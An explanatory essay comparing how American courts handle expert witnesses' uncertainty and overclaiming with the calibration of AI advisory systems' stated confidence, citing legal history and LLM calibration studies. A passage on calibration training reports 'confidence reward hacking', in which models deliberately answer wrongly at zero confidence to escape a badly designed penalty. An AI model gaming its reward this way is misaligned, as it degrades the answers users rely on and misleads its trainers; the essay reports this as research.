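# What courts' handling of expert uncertainty suggests for AI advisory systems

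## How courts use expert opinion and where AI advice resembles it

A listener who cannot check an adviser's reasoning still has to decide how far to trust the advice. Courts face this problem whenever they hear an expert witness, who may give opinions as well as observed facts because of special knowledge. A pathologist might tell a jury how someone died, or an engineer might explain why a brake failed. Jurors need these witnesses because they cannot work out the answers themselves. People face a similar problem when they consult an AI advisory system, meaning an AI system whose output a person weighs before making a decision. A doctor reading a suggested diagnosis gets a conclusion and some indication of how firm it is, but can seldom test either.

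Courts have dealt with expert uncertainty for well over a century, and their written reasons make that experience unusually easy to study. Much of it is a record of failure. For long periods, judges let experts overclaim, that is, state conclusions more strongly or more broadly than their methods supported.

### Who does what at a trial

In an American trial, one side (the proponent) usually hires the expert and asks the court to hear the testimony. The judge decides whether to admit it. The opposing party may cross-examine the expert, call its own expert, and argue that the testimony deserves little belief. The factfinder, who is the jury or, in a trial without one, the judge, then decides what happened.

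A witness can be knowledgeable without being an expert in this sense. The committee notes printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) and the rule before it borrow an example from a Tennessee case: an ordinary witness with the right experience may testify that a stain looked like blood, but only an expert may testify that bruising around the eyes indicates a skull injury. The court has to look harder at whoever testifies about the bruising because only specialists can follow that reasoning, while ordinary people can follow the reasoning about the stain.

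Experts who signal doubt or limits, with words such as "may" or "consistent with," can also lose business. Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, quotes a federal judge's summary of survey findings: 84 percent of lawyers said that how adamantly an expert supported their position was important in choosing one, and 64 percent of experts believed that a willingness to draw firm conclusions helped them get hired. Capra, a law professor and longtime reporter to the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, explains that a qualified opinion persuades factfinders less, even when the qualification is proper.

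Judges have often confused the admissibility of expert opinion with its weight. Admissibility is whether the factfinder may hear the evidence, which the judge decides. Weight is how much the factfinder lets admitted evidence count. Suppose an expert on a drug's side effects has read most of the research. If the judge finds that reading sufficient to support the opinion, the missing studies affect only its weight, and the opposing lawyer can raise them in cross-examination. If the expert has read too little to support any opinion, the judge should exclude the testimony. The party offering the expert must show that the opinion is reliable, not that it is right, so a judge may properly admit two experts who contradict each other.

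### From Frye to Daubert

The first widely used test for scientific testimony came from a murder case. James Frye confessed in 1921 to shooting a Washington physician and later withdrew the confession. His lawyers brought in William Marston, a psychologist who believed that lying raises systolic blood pressure in a recognizable pattern. Marston tested Frye in jail and pronounced the confession "a lie from start to finish." As *Frye's Backstory* (2014) recounts, the trial judge would not let Marston testify, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

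The appeals court upheld that ruling in *Frye v. The United States* (Van Orsdel, 1923). The judge wrote that courts would go a long way in admitting testimony drawn from a well-recognized scientific principle, but the principle had to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs." Marston's test had not gained that acceptance. The general acceptance requirement became known as the Frye test, and some states still use it.

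Marston's confidence looks worse in hindsight. Around the time of the trial, John Larson, another pioneer of lie detection, wrote to him offering records of people who had lied with no appreciable change in blood pressure. Marston also intended jurors to receive the expert's conclusion without the data. When the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore suggested amplifying the readings so that jurors could watch them move, Marston declined, saying that "interpretation of the record should be made only by experts."

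General acceptance is a rough filter. A judge applying it can more or less count heads among the scientists concerned, and the count proves little if the whole field is unreliable. (The Supreme Court later gave astrology as its example.) The test can also keep out sound work that is merely new. In 1993 the Court took up a case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, in which families claimed that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. The trial judge had excluded their experts because scientists did not generally accept the experts' methods for proving causation. The Supreme Court unanimously held that general acceptance could no longer be the sole test in federal courts. Judges now had to examine reliability themselves, a duty known as gatekeeping, and the Court offered five factors to help:

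1. whether anyone has tested the technique or theory, or could;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential rate of error;
4. whether standards exist to control its use;
5. how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

No single factor decides whether expert testimony is admissible. National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a guide for judges, describes the change as dramatic because judges could no longer leave the decision to the scientific community. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected in dissent that judges would have to become "amateur scientists." The objection persists, and a hospital manager choosing a diagnostic system could raise it too.

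When the Bendectin case went back to the lower court, the judges again rejected the families' experts. The experts had done their research for the lawsuit, no journal had reviewed it, and they had not explained their method. The judges said the court had received only the experts' qualifications, conclusions and assurances of reliability, and "that's not enough." An AI system's fluent statement of confidence is the same kind of assurance. It may well be accurate, but the listener can't know that from the statement alone.

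In *Daubert*, the Court told judges to look at an expert's methods, not the conclusions they produced. This left room for overclaiming, because an expert can use a sound method and still exaggerate what it shows. In 1997 the Court conceded that methods and conclusions "are not entirely distinct" and allowed judges to exclude an opinion when too great an analytical gap separated it from the data. Two years later it extended judges' gatekeeping role from scientific testimony to all expert testimony.

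### Rule 702 after December 2023

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now governs expert testimony in federal courts. A qualified expert may testify if the proponent shows the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the factfinder understand the evidence or decide a fact in dispute;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods;
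- the opinion itself reflects a reliable use of those methods on the facts at hand.

Rule 702's reliability requirements date from 2000, and the burden of proof already applied through cross-references. Many judges did not apply it and treated thin data and misapplied methods as questions of weight for the jury. They could cite *Daubert*, which recommends vigorous cross-examination as the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence, but readers who favored that line tended to overlook that it covers only admissible evidence. The amendment that took effect on December 1, 2023 added the burden, "more likely than not," to the rule's text.

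It also changed the fourth requirement. Before, the expert had to have "reliably applied" the methods; now the *opinion* must reflect a reliable application. Capra describes the years of argument behind this small change. A 2016 report by the president's science advisers had criticized forensic testimony, and Capra's own digest of federal criminal cases found overstatement by a forensic expert in about a quarter of them. Capra therefore drafted a flat ban on overstating the conclusions that the methods reasonably support. The Department of Justice opposed it, preferring to rely on its own guidelines for its examiners. Several committee members worried that lawyers would fight over every adverb, and that a judge might have to rule on whether a crash expert could say a driver "definitely" caused the accident. The committee compromised on the new wording of the fourth requirement.

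The committee could then write an explanatory note, which is printed in the U.S. Code and is far more direct than the rule. In it, the committee wrote that forensic experts should avoid claiming absolute or 100 percent certainty, or a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty," if their method is subjective and therefore open to error. Where possible, the judge should get an estimate of the method's error rate, based where appropriate on studies of how often it gives accurate results. An expert who compares features, such as the marks on two bullets, may offer only the inferences that a reliable application of the method can support. The committee reasoned that jurors who lack the knowledge to evaluate a method may also be unable to tell when an expert has gone beyond it. But it told judges not to "nitpick" in search of perfect wording, and it left in place any legal requirement that experts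 give an opinion to a particular degree of certainty.

It is less clear whether judges have changed their habits. Law360's *How Amended Rule 702 Affects Testimony In Patent Litigation* (2025) compared patent rulings from 2022 and 2024 and found a fairly limited effect; some courts had not acknowledged the new text. The consultancy CRA found that the 2024 exclusion rate was only slightly above the overall rate for 2015 to 2023. Appeals courts look more receptive. *Amended Rule 702 in 2025–26* (Mickus, Gray and colleagues, 2026) counts arguably ten federal circuits that now apply the amendment as the committee intended, but it also reports that several of the ten still repeat older, laxer doctrine. The paper is written for defense lawyers, who gain when judges exclude plaintiffs' experts. None of these counts measures whether forensic experts in criminal trials, whose overclaiming prompted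 the reform, now claim less.

### Calibration

To tell whether an expert sounds too sure, a judge needs to compare the expert's stated confidence with the share of the expert's statements that prove correct. The match between the two is called calibration. An adviser who gives 100 answers and says "90% sure" for each is overconfident by 20 percentage points if 70 are right, and underconfident by 7 points if 97 are right.

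A model is perfectly calibrated when, at every level of stated confidence, the share of its answers that are correct equals that confidence (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). For example, answers marked 60 percent should be right 60 percent of the time.

A person deciding when to get a second opinion needs an adviser that is well calibrated and can also separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues treat the second ability as a distinct property, which they call ranking performance. A system that attaches "70% sure" to every answer and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers to double-check.

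Trials offer almost no chance to measure either. A jury hears one expert give one opinion, and often nobody learns the truth independently of the verdict. The error rate in *Daubert*'s list is the closest measure, but it describes a method across many cases, and an expert can quote a low rate and still overstate a conclusion in the case at hand. Wording adds to the difficulty, because nobody can score a phrase like "consistent with," which doesn't correspond to any particular share of correct answers. Percentages can at least be checked, as can the likelihood ratios that some DNA software reports, which give how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

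### Where the comparison breaks down

An opposing party is the most important thing a trial has that a conversation with an AI system usually lacks. That party has a reason to find the weak point in the expert's opinion, and often has a rival expert to help. Even the judge's gatekeeping depends on the opposing party, because under Rule 702 a judge need not make any finding of reliability unless someone objects. An expert whom nobody challenges may therefore reach the jury without any screening. A patient reading medical advice from an AI system at home has nobody to object on their behalf.

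The patient has no visible gatekeeper either. The developer may have tested the system before release, and a hospital may have reviewed it before buying it, but normally neither will have ruled on the answer to this patient's question. The system also gives that answer without an oath or a penalty for lying. A trial leaves a record that a higher court can read if the losing side appeals, although this protection is limited because appeals courts overturn rulings on expert testimony only for abuse of discretion. A chat log can be stored indefinitely without anyone being responsible for reading it.

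Some differences favor the user of an AI advisory system. Jurors mostly sit and listen, while the user can ask as many questions as they like. They can request the strongest case against the system's answer, change one fact to see whether the conclusion changes, or start again with different wording. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), which also covers a proposed Rule 707 for AI evidence, states that an AI process "cannot be cross-examined." That is right in the courtroom sense, because nobody can put a program under oath. The user also lacks a cross-examiner's preparation and may not know which question would expose a mistake, and the replies come from the same source as the original advice.

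The larger advantage of AI systems is that they are easier to test. Validation means trying a method on cases with known answers, under conditions like those in which it will be used. A human expert might testify a few dozen times in a career, on different questions, with no answer key. An evaluator can give an AI system thousands of solved cases, record its stated confidence each time, and compute its calibration, which a court can only guess at for a human expert. The results apply only to the extent that the test cases resemble the real ones. Furman's committee lists "function creep," the use of a system for purposes nobody intended, among its concerns about AI evidence, and a good score on textbook cases does not establish how well a system will do with an unusual patient.

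Courts have mostly worried about experts who sound too sure. For AI advice, excessive hedging deserves equal attention, because current systems match or beat human experts on many tasks. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100 on some diagnostic question but describes every answer as a tentative guess, and a doctor is right 80 times in 100 unaided. If the hedging persuades the doctor to ignore the system, 15 more patients in every 100 get the wrong diagnosis than if the doctor had followed it. Courts can make a similar mistake by setting too high a bar for expert testimony. The Supreme Court thought the Frye test too austere because it shut out reliable evidence, and in 2023 the rules committee criticized courts that admitted an expert only if the testimony would "appreciably" help. The aim for AI advice is appropriate reliance, which means accepting it when it is right and rejecting it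 when it is wrong. Uniform caution makes that as difficult as uniform certainty does, because both describe good and bad answers in the same way.

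## The phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty"

Near the end of an expert's testimony, American lawyers often ask whether the witness holds the opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty," and the witness says yes. Doctors vouch for "medical" certainty and engineers for "engineering" certainty. No scientific field has settled what level of confidence the phrase stands for, although it sounds like a measure of how sure the expert is.

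### How a lawyer's question became a custom

The National Commission on Forensic Science, a federal advisory body whose work led to the Office of the Attorney General's *Recommendations of the National Commission on Forensic Science* (2016), traced the use of this phrase to doctors' testimony in civil injury suits. Doctors had to predict an injury's future effects on the patient. To keep out guesswork, courts required them to express some degree of certainty.

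The earliest use of the phrase for scientific evidence that the Commission could find was in *Herbst v. Levy*, a 1935 Illinois case about a capsized boat. According to Weiss and LaPorte's *Uncertainty Ahead*, a 2018 article for the National Institute of Justice, a lawyer gave the plaintiffs' expert, Fred Ludolph, the boat's speed, the number of passengers and the water conditions, then asked whether he could determine the cause "with reasonable scientific certainty." The wording was the lawyer's own style, and no judge had required it.

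In 1969 a federal appeals court tied the wording to admissibility in *Twin City Plaza v. Central Surety*, writing that judges should generally admit a skilled expert's answer if he based it on what he believed to be reasonable scientific or engineering certainty. The court did not explain what such certainty meant or why an expert should need it. Its test also relied on the expert's own belief, so in effect the witness decided whether his answer met it.

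Neither *Frye* nor *Daubert* nor Rule 702 requires the phrase. In *Daubert* the Supreme Court remarked that there are arguably no certainties in science. But lawyers had learned that a judge might exclude the testimony of a doctor who left the words out, and the words were easy to add. The evidence scholar David Kaye called the phrase "legal mumbo jumbo" and collected variants of it, including "architectural certainty" and even "legal certainty."

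### The Commission's objections

On March 22, 2016, the Commission voted to recommend that the Justice Department drop the phrase, with 86 percent in favor, 7 percent against and 7 percent abstaining. Its first objection was that the phrase has no scientific meaning. Scientists do not use it outside court, even when announcing a discovery such as a new planet.

The Commission also objected that no field has a threshold for "reasonable" certainty, so each witness sets their own. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" has no numerical threshold either, but jurors can place it above the two lower standards of proof, "more likely than not" and "clear and convincing." "Reasonable certainty" is also confusing when the expert's conclusion is itself a probability. If an expert is reasonably certain that a mark *probably* came from a particular tool, it is unclear how sure the expert is that it did.

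In *Burke v. Town of Walpole*, a 2005 bite-mark case, a federal appeals court had to decide what the phrase meant in an arrest warrant. It consulted a law dictionary and concluded that the phrase meant "more likely than not," which is anything over 50 percent. The Commission thought jurors were more likely to take it to mean 95 percent certainty, or proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

On September 6, 2016, the Office of the Attorney General told the Justice Department's laboratories to make sure their examiners did not use the phrase, and told the department's prosecutors to avoid it unless a judge or the law required it. The order did not bind state or local laboratories, prosecutors or courts. The department later wrote more detailed wording rules for individual forensic fields.

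### Why lawyers kept it

Weiss and LaPorte reported in 2018 that very few states required the phrase but many still asked for it. Some law schools taught it, and state and local courts heard it every day. Lawyers had no agreed replacement, and those who dropped the phrase risked an objection for little gain. Forensic science ranges from DNA to computer files, so one expression can hardly suit all of it.

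The phrase can also be defended as a way to screen out speculation. An expert who has to vouch for reasonable certainty cannot openly offer a hunch. Weiss and LaPorte saw no sign that lawyers meant to confuse anyone; the lawyers used the phrase as shorthand for an opinion that is more than conjecture.

The argument works best for medical causation, where the phrase has a definition. An injured plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury, and *Black's Law Dictionary* defines "reasonable medical certainty" by the same standard. A doctor who can say only that a drug *might* have caused an illness doesn't meet that standard, and requiring the phrase makes this clear. But "certainty" is an odd word for a standard that a 51 percent probability would meet.

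Virginia's evidence rule has a better phrase for much the same idea. An expert may give an opinion "established with a reasonable degree of probability," or may present data from which the factfinder can work out that probability. The rule separately bars speculative testimony. The rule doesn't define how much probability is reasonable, but jurors who hear the data can judge for themselves.

The phrase does very little to screen forensic testimony in criminal trials, because an examiner with a poor method can say it as easily as one with a good method. The Commission pointed out that *Frye* and *Daubert*, properly applied, already exclude speculation. Hawaii's Supreme Court had reached a similar position in 2014, when it told trial judges not to require the phrase but let them exclude opinions based on speculation or mere possibility.

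It is unknown whether the phrase misled jurors. Weiss and LaPorte found no study that had tested it, so both the Commission's worry and the lawyers' defense rested on argument. The nearest evidence came from three mock-jury experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer of Arizona State University. The expert's experience and display of confidence increased the credibility of testimony the most. When the expert admitted that the analysis might contain errors, mock jurors valued bite-mark evidence less but found fingerprint evidence more credible. If a confident manner matters that much, removing one phrase may have little effect.

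### What a language model means by "likely"

AI advisory systems also use stock phrases to express confidence. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model "has learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right." If so, a model's "very likely" would be much like the courtroom phrase, a customary expression that isn't based on measured accuracy.

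Models interpret expressions of probability roughly as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, to rate 11 such expressions from 0 to 100. The models ranked them in the same order as people had in earlier studies, but gave somewhat higher numbers for most. The largest disagreement was over "possible," which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People's own interpretations of that word also vary widely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), cites studies in which it stood for anything from 17 to 89 percent.

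A model may use confidence phrases inaccurately even if it can state their usual meanings. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questions using confidence phrases, then fitted a number to each phrase so that the numbers best predicted which answers were correct. On a set of science questions, the fitted value for "very likely" was 0.36, while people read it as 0.85. "Almost certain" was 0.68, against 0.92 for people. "Likely" was zero, probably because the fit drew on only about 300 questions and the model seldom used the word. The exact values deserve little trust, but a user who took GPT-4o's "very likely" at face value would have been badly overconfident.

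A private vocabulary could still be useful if the model used it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's underlying confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted the first. They then averaged that confidence over the sentences containing a given hedge. For GPT-5, a hedge's average on one dataset predicted the underlying confidence on new questions with a typical error of 0.11 when the questions came from the same dataset and 0.26 when they came from other datasets.

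The ranking of the hedges was more stable across tasks, although much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 once Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. The Commission complained that "reasonable certainty" meant something different for each witness, but with these models the meaning of a hedge can change between tasks even within a single model.

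### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually summarize calibration with a number called expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct, ignoring whether the gap is positive or negative. Then they average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of all the answers:

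ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence. These figures are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

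The ECE is 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.15, where 0 would be perfect. Stated confidence therefore differs from actual accuracy by 15 percentage points on average.

The ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If someone merges the first two rows, the system's underconfidence at 50 percent cancels most of its overconfidence at 70 percent. The merged bin has an average confidence of 62 percent and 60 percent correct answers, and the ECE drops to 0.11 although no answer has changed. ECE also doesn't measure ranking performance. Researchers measure that with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for a coin flip.

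### How accurate is a stated "90 percent"?

How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions covering spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, word-for-word recall of books, and facts unavailable to the models. Each model gave a percentage confidence with its answer. GPT-5 at its standard setting had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.067 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, had 0.344. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.053. The volunteer answered 70.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7 percent for the most accurate model.

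Some of the remaining error was excessive caution. When asked for something like the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the better models tended to state 25 percent confidence, the odds of a blind guess among four options, even though they were right far more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider understating confidence the safer mistake for most uses, but it leaves users unaware that the model's guess is much better than chance.

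Ordinary prose did much worse on harder factual questions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) used people's ratings of how confident various hedged sentences sounded to score models' answers. On SimpleQA, which consists of short but difficult factual questions, GPT-5's normal answers had an ECE of 0.47 and Claude Sonnet 4's had 0.54. Telling the models to hedge when unsure cut Claude's ECE to 0.20 and raised its AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, but barely changed GPT-5's results. Asking for a percentage instead of words gave an ECE of 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Claude, so using numbers did not by itself fix the calibration problem.

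A similarly large gap appears in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of settling each one at 50 percent or higher. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 62 percent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.51.

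Solving nine conjectures is impressive, and the study's design exaggerates the model's overconfidence. The model chose the problems, so any conjecture whose difficulty it overestimated was left out. It was also forecasting the outcome of work it had not begun, which is harder than judging a finished answer. The forecasts were still useful, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use the percentages to decide what to try first, without trusting any of them as the actual probability of success.

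### Training a model to know when it is right

Developers often improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior leads to rewarded answers. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as well as knowledge, and misplaced confidence is not penalized. The market for expert witnesses has a similar flaw, since lawyers prefer experts who sound firm.

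*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared gap between that number and the model's stated confidence. A correct answer at 90 percent confidence receives 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. A wrong answer at 90 percent receives 0 − 0.9² = −0.81, while a wrong answer at 10 percent loses only 0.01. If an answer has a chance *p* of being correct, the model maximizes its average reward by stating exactly *p*. That average is then *p*², so it rises as the answer becomes more likely to be correct.

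The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. Suppose developers reward calibration alone, and the model has a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries to answer and honestly states 60 percent confidence, its average penalty is 0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, it receives no penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that models trained on practical datasets learn to do it selectively when rewards are badly designed. Under Damani's combined reward, the honest attempt receives an average reward of 0.36, while the deliberate wrong answer receives zero.

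Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used worked examples instead of rewards. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how well the answers agreed, looked up how often answers with that level of agreement had been correct, and trained the model on the resulting percentages. When they skipped the lookup and trained the model to report raw agreement, its expected calibration error on academic questions was 0.31 rather than 0.05, because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

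Both methods worked very well on the kind of question used in training and less well elsewhere:

| Study and model | Test questions | ECE without calibration training | ECE with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Same task as training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Six new datasets, average | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | Academic questions, as in training | 0.61 | 0.04 |
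| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | Medicine, new | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | Law, new | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | Common misconceptions, new | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Damani's model is compared with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which had made calibration on the new datasets slightly worse than it was before reinforcement learning (0.46 against 0.40). The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy.

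In the last row, training made calibration worse. Steyvers and colleagues also found that a model trained to state a percentage got no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on both skills together reduced the error in medicine and law to 0.15, but the error on common misconceptions was still higher than the untrained model's. So training can improve calibration, contrary to the most pessimistic reading of the position paper, but good calibration in one subject doesn't guarantee it in another.

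### What a usable confidence term needs

A confidence term needs a published meaning. A developer might state that "likely" marks answers with an estimated 70 to 85 percent chance of being right. Medical causation cases show that even an awkward phrase can be useful once lawyers agree on what it means. A number such as "90 percent" needs no separate definition, which is a good reason to prefer numbers where a system can produce them.

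The term also needs a record of how often statements that used it proved correct. Courts could never compile one for "reasonable scientific certainty" because they seldom learn whether an expert was right. Such a record is feasible for an AI advisory system, but it has to specify the model version and the type of question, because calibration varies so much between tasks. A radiology department, for example, should want the figures for scans like its own.

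With such a record, even a badly calibrated number becomes usable. Khaitan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved three of the eight problems for which it put its chance of success between 80 and 89 percent. Eight problems are far too few to rely on, but if the pattern held over several hundred, a mathematician could read "82 percent" as "about 38 percent."

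## FBI hair comparison testimony and the wording rules that followed

From the 1970s until DNA testing of hair became routine around 2000, FBI examiners testified across the United States about hairs they had compared under a microscope. They often claimed much more than the method could support. The FBI eventually reviewed the transcripts and acknowledged the overstatement, and the Justice Department wrote rules on how its examiners may word their conclusions. Some AI developers have since written rules on how confident a model should sound.

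### What a microscope can show

An examiner puts a hair from the crime scene next to hairs from a known person and compares features such as pigment, surface scales and the core. If the hairs differ significantly, the examiner excludes that person as the source. If they don't, the person might be the source, but so might anyone else whose hair looks the same. The Department of Justice, in a background paper, calls the method valid and reliable within those limits but accepts that nobody knows how many people share a given set of features.

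Hairs also vary on a single head, so the examiner compares the crime-scene hair with the whole range in a sample of perhaps 25 or 50. Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* that this makes a coincidental fit more likely, because an examiner may find matching pigment in one hair and a matching core in another. They wrote the study for the National Registry of Exonerations, an archive of American convictions later overturned on new evidence of innocence.

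In the 1970s the Canadian researcher Barry Gaudette tried to estimate how often two head hairs cannot be told apart. He reported that only nine pairs were indistinguishable in 370,230 comparisons, or about one in 41,000. Other scientists criticized his methods, and even the Department of Justice, which cites his work with approval, accepts that no valid statistic exists for a hair association.

Mitochondrial DNA survives in hairs that have no root, so it can be used to partly check microscopic hair comparisons. In a 2002 study, it ruled out the suspected source in 9 of 80 microscopic associations. The researchers warned against reading this as an error rate, because an examiner who reports that someone *could* be the source is not mistaken if DNA later excludes that person. But a juror who took every association as proof of identity would have been wrong in at least 9 of the 80 cases.

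### Rereading the transcripts

Specialists knew about these limits long before the FBI acted. By 1976, Gaudette held that examiners should never name one person as the source of a hair, and senior FBI staff agreed by 1985. In 1995, the judge in O.J. Simpson's murder trial barred an FBI examiner from using the word "match." Yet the FBI had no written standards for explaining hair results in court until 2012, according to *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony from unit* (2015).

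The review began that year, after courts had exonerated three men whom FBI hair testimony had helped convict. The FBI and the Justice Department worked with two groups that represent defendants' interests, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Together they agreed on what the science could support. An examiner could properly place the defendant in a pool of possible sources, provided the testimony gave no hint of how big the pool was. (They made an exception for hairs with unusual features, such as signs of a rare disease.) Reviewers then looked for three kinds of overclaiming:

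- The examiner stated or implied that the hair came from one person and nobody else.
- The examiner gave a probability, or called a coincidental match rare, without valid data.
- The examiner cited past casework, such as thousands of hairs examined and hardly any two people's hairs that looked alike, as proof that this conclusion was right.

Casework is poor evidence of an examiner's accuracy because examiners seldom learn where the hairs really came from. Comparing 10,000 hairs gives an examiner experience, but it doesn't show how often the comparisons were right.

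The partners announced their first results in April 2015, in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015). Examiners had given incriminating testimony in 268 of the trials reviewed by then, and 257 of those transcripts (96 percent) contained at least one error. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and errors appeared in 33 of their cases. Nine of the 35 had been executed, and five had died of other causes on death row. Twenty-six of the FBI's 28 hair examiners had made such errors in testimony or laboratory reports.

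An "error" here means a statement that went beyond the science. The 96 percent figure doesn't measure how often the examiners linked a hair to the wrong person or how many of the defendants were innocent.

The difference between acceptable and erroneous wording could also be very small. Reviewers accepted testimony that a hair was consistent with the defendant's hair *sample* but marked an error when the examiner said the hair was consistent with coming from the *defendant*. David Kaye, the critic of "reasonable certainty," objected that both statements are scientifically sound, although jurors may misunderstand them, and that counting the second as an error inflates the total. His objection is fair, but it is impossible to tell how much the total would fall without such errors because the FBI has never published the transcripts, the case names or a count of each type of error.

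### Reports, testimony and causes

By 2018 the review had covered 484 transcripts, of which 450 (93 percent) contained errors. Where reviewers had no transcript, they used laboratory reports, and only 856 of those 1,729 reports (50 percent) contained errors. Myron Scholberg, the examiner in the Emerson Stevens case, for example, was more careful in his report than in court. He wrote that a hair "could have originated from" the victim. At the trial he added that it had "a unique pattern," and according to the prosecutor he also testified that two people were unlikely to have hair he couldn't tell apart.

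Cole and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap between reports and testimony is that examiners wanted to help win the trial. There are also more mundane explanations. Testimony is much longer than a report, so it offers more chances for error, and many of the reports probably came from cases that ended in guilty pleas, where the other evidence may have been stronger. Comparing reports and testimony from the same cases would help settle this, but nobody has published such a comparison.

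The consultancy ABS Group investigated the causes on the FBI's behalf. It mainly blamed insufficient leadership and overconfident laboratory managers, and it noted that examiners had no explicit criteria for when a statement went too far.

Cross-examination often failed to correct the testimony and sometimes made it worse. At the 1989 Pennsylvania murder trial of Drew Whitley, who was later exonerated, the examiner Dorothy Menges first said that the hair fragments were too small to call microscopically consistent with Whitley's. The defense lawyer pressed her on what she did mean, and the judge asked several times whether the hairs were consistent. She eventually said yes, then took it back. Her last answer was that the hairs "would have come from one individual." She may have meant only that all the crime-scene hairs came from the same person, but jurors could easily have thought she meant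 Whitley.

### Careful wording and wrongful convictions

The FBI had trained hundreds of state and local examiners, so their testimony might have been just as flawed. To check, Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's criteria to 99 exoneration cases in which a state or local examiner had linked a hair to the defendant or the victim. The examiner had overclaimed in 39 percent of them. In the other 61 percent, the testimony stayed within the FBI's limits but still helped convict someone who was later exonerated. At Steven Avery's 1985 trial in Wisconsin, for example, the examiner conceded that she could say only that it was "not impossible" for a hair on his shirt to be the victim's.

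Cole and colleagues conclude that the presence of forensic evidence against the defendant mattered more to jurors than its wording. Exonerations alone can't establish this, because they leave out every trial in which jurors heard a cautious expert and acquitted. Some support comes from a Texas audit of 58 convictions, which were included whether or not the defendant had since been exonerated. It found overclaiming in 25 of them, or 43 percent. Overclaiming was no more common among the exonerations than in the Texas sample, although it should have been if it were especially likely to lead to wrongful convictions. Both samples are small, though, and Cole's group often lacked full transcripts.

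If they are right, better wording won't protect defendants from a weak method. A judge would have to limit or exclude the evidence itself.

### The Justice Department's rules

The Justice Department chose to regulate examiners' wording. In *Approval of Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports* (2018), the deputy attorney general approved the first set of rules, which covered fingerprints, and promised to review such rules at least once a year. He also gave the department's laboratories six months to start monitoring their examiners' testimony. Rules for other fields followed.

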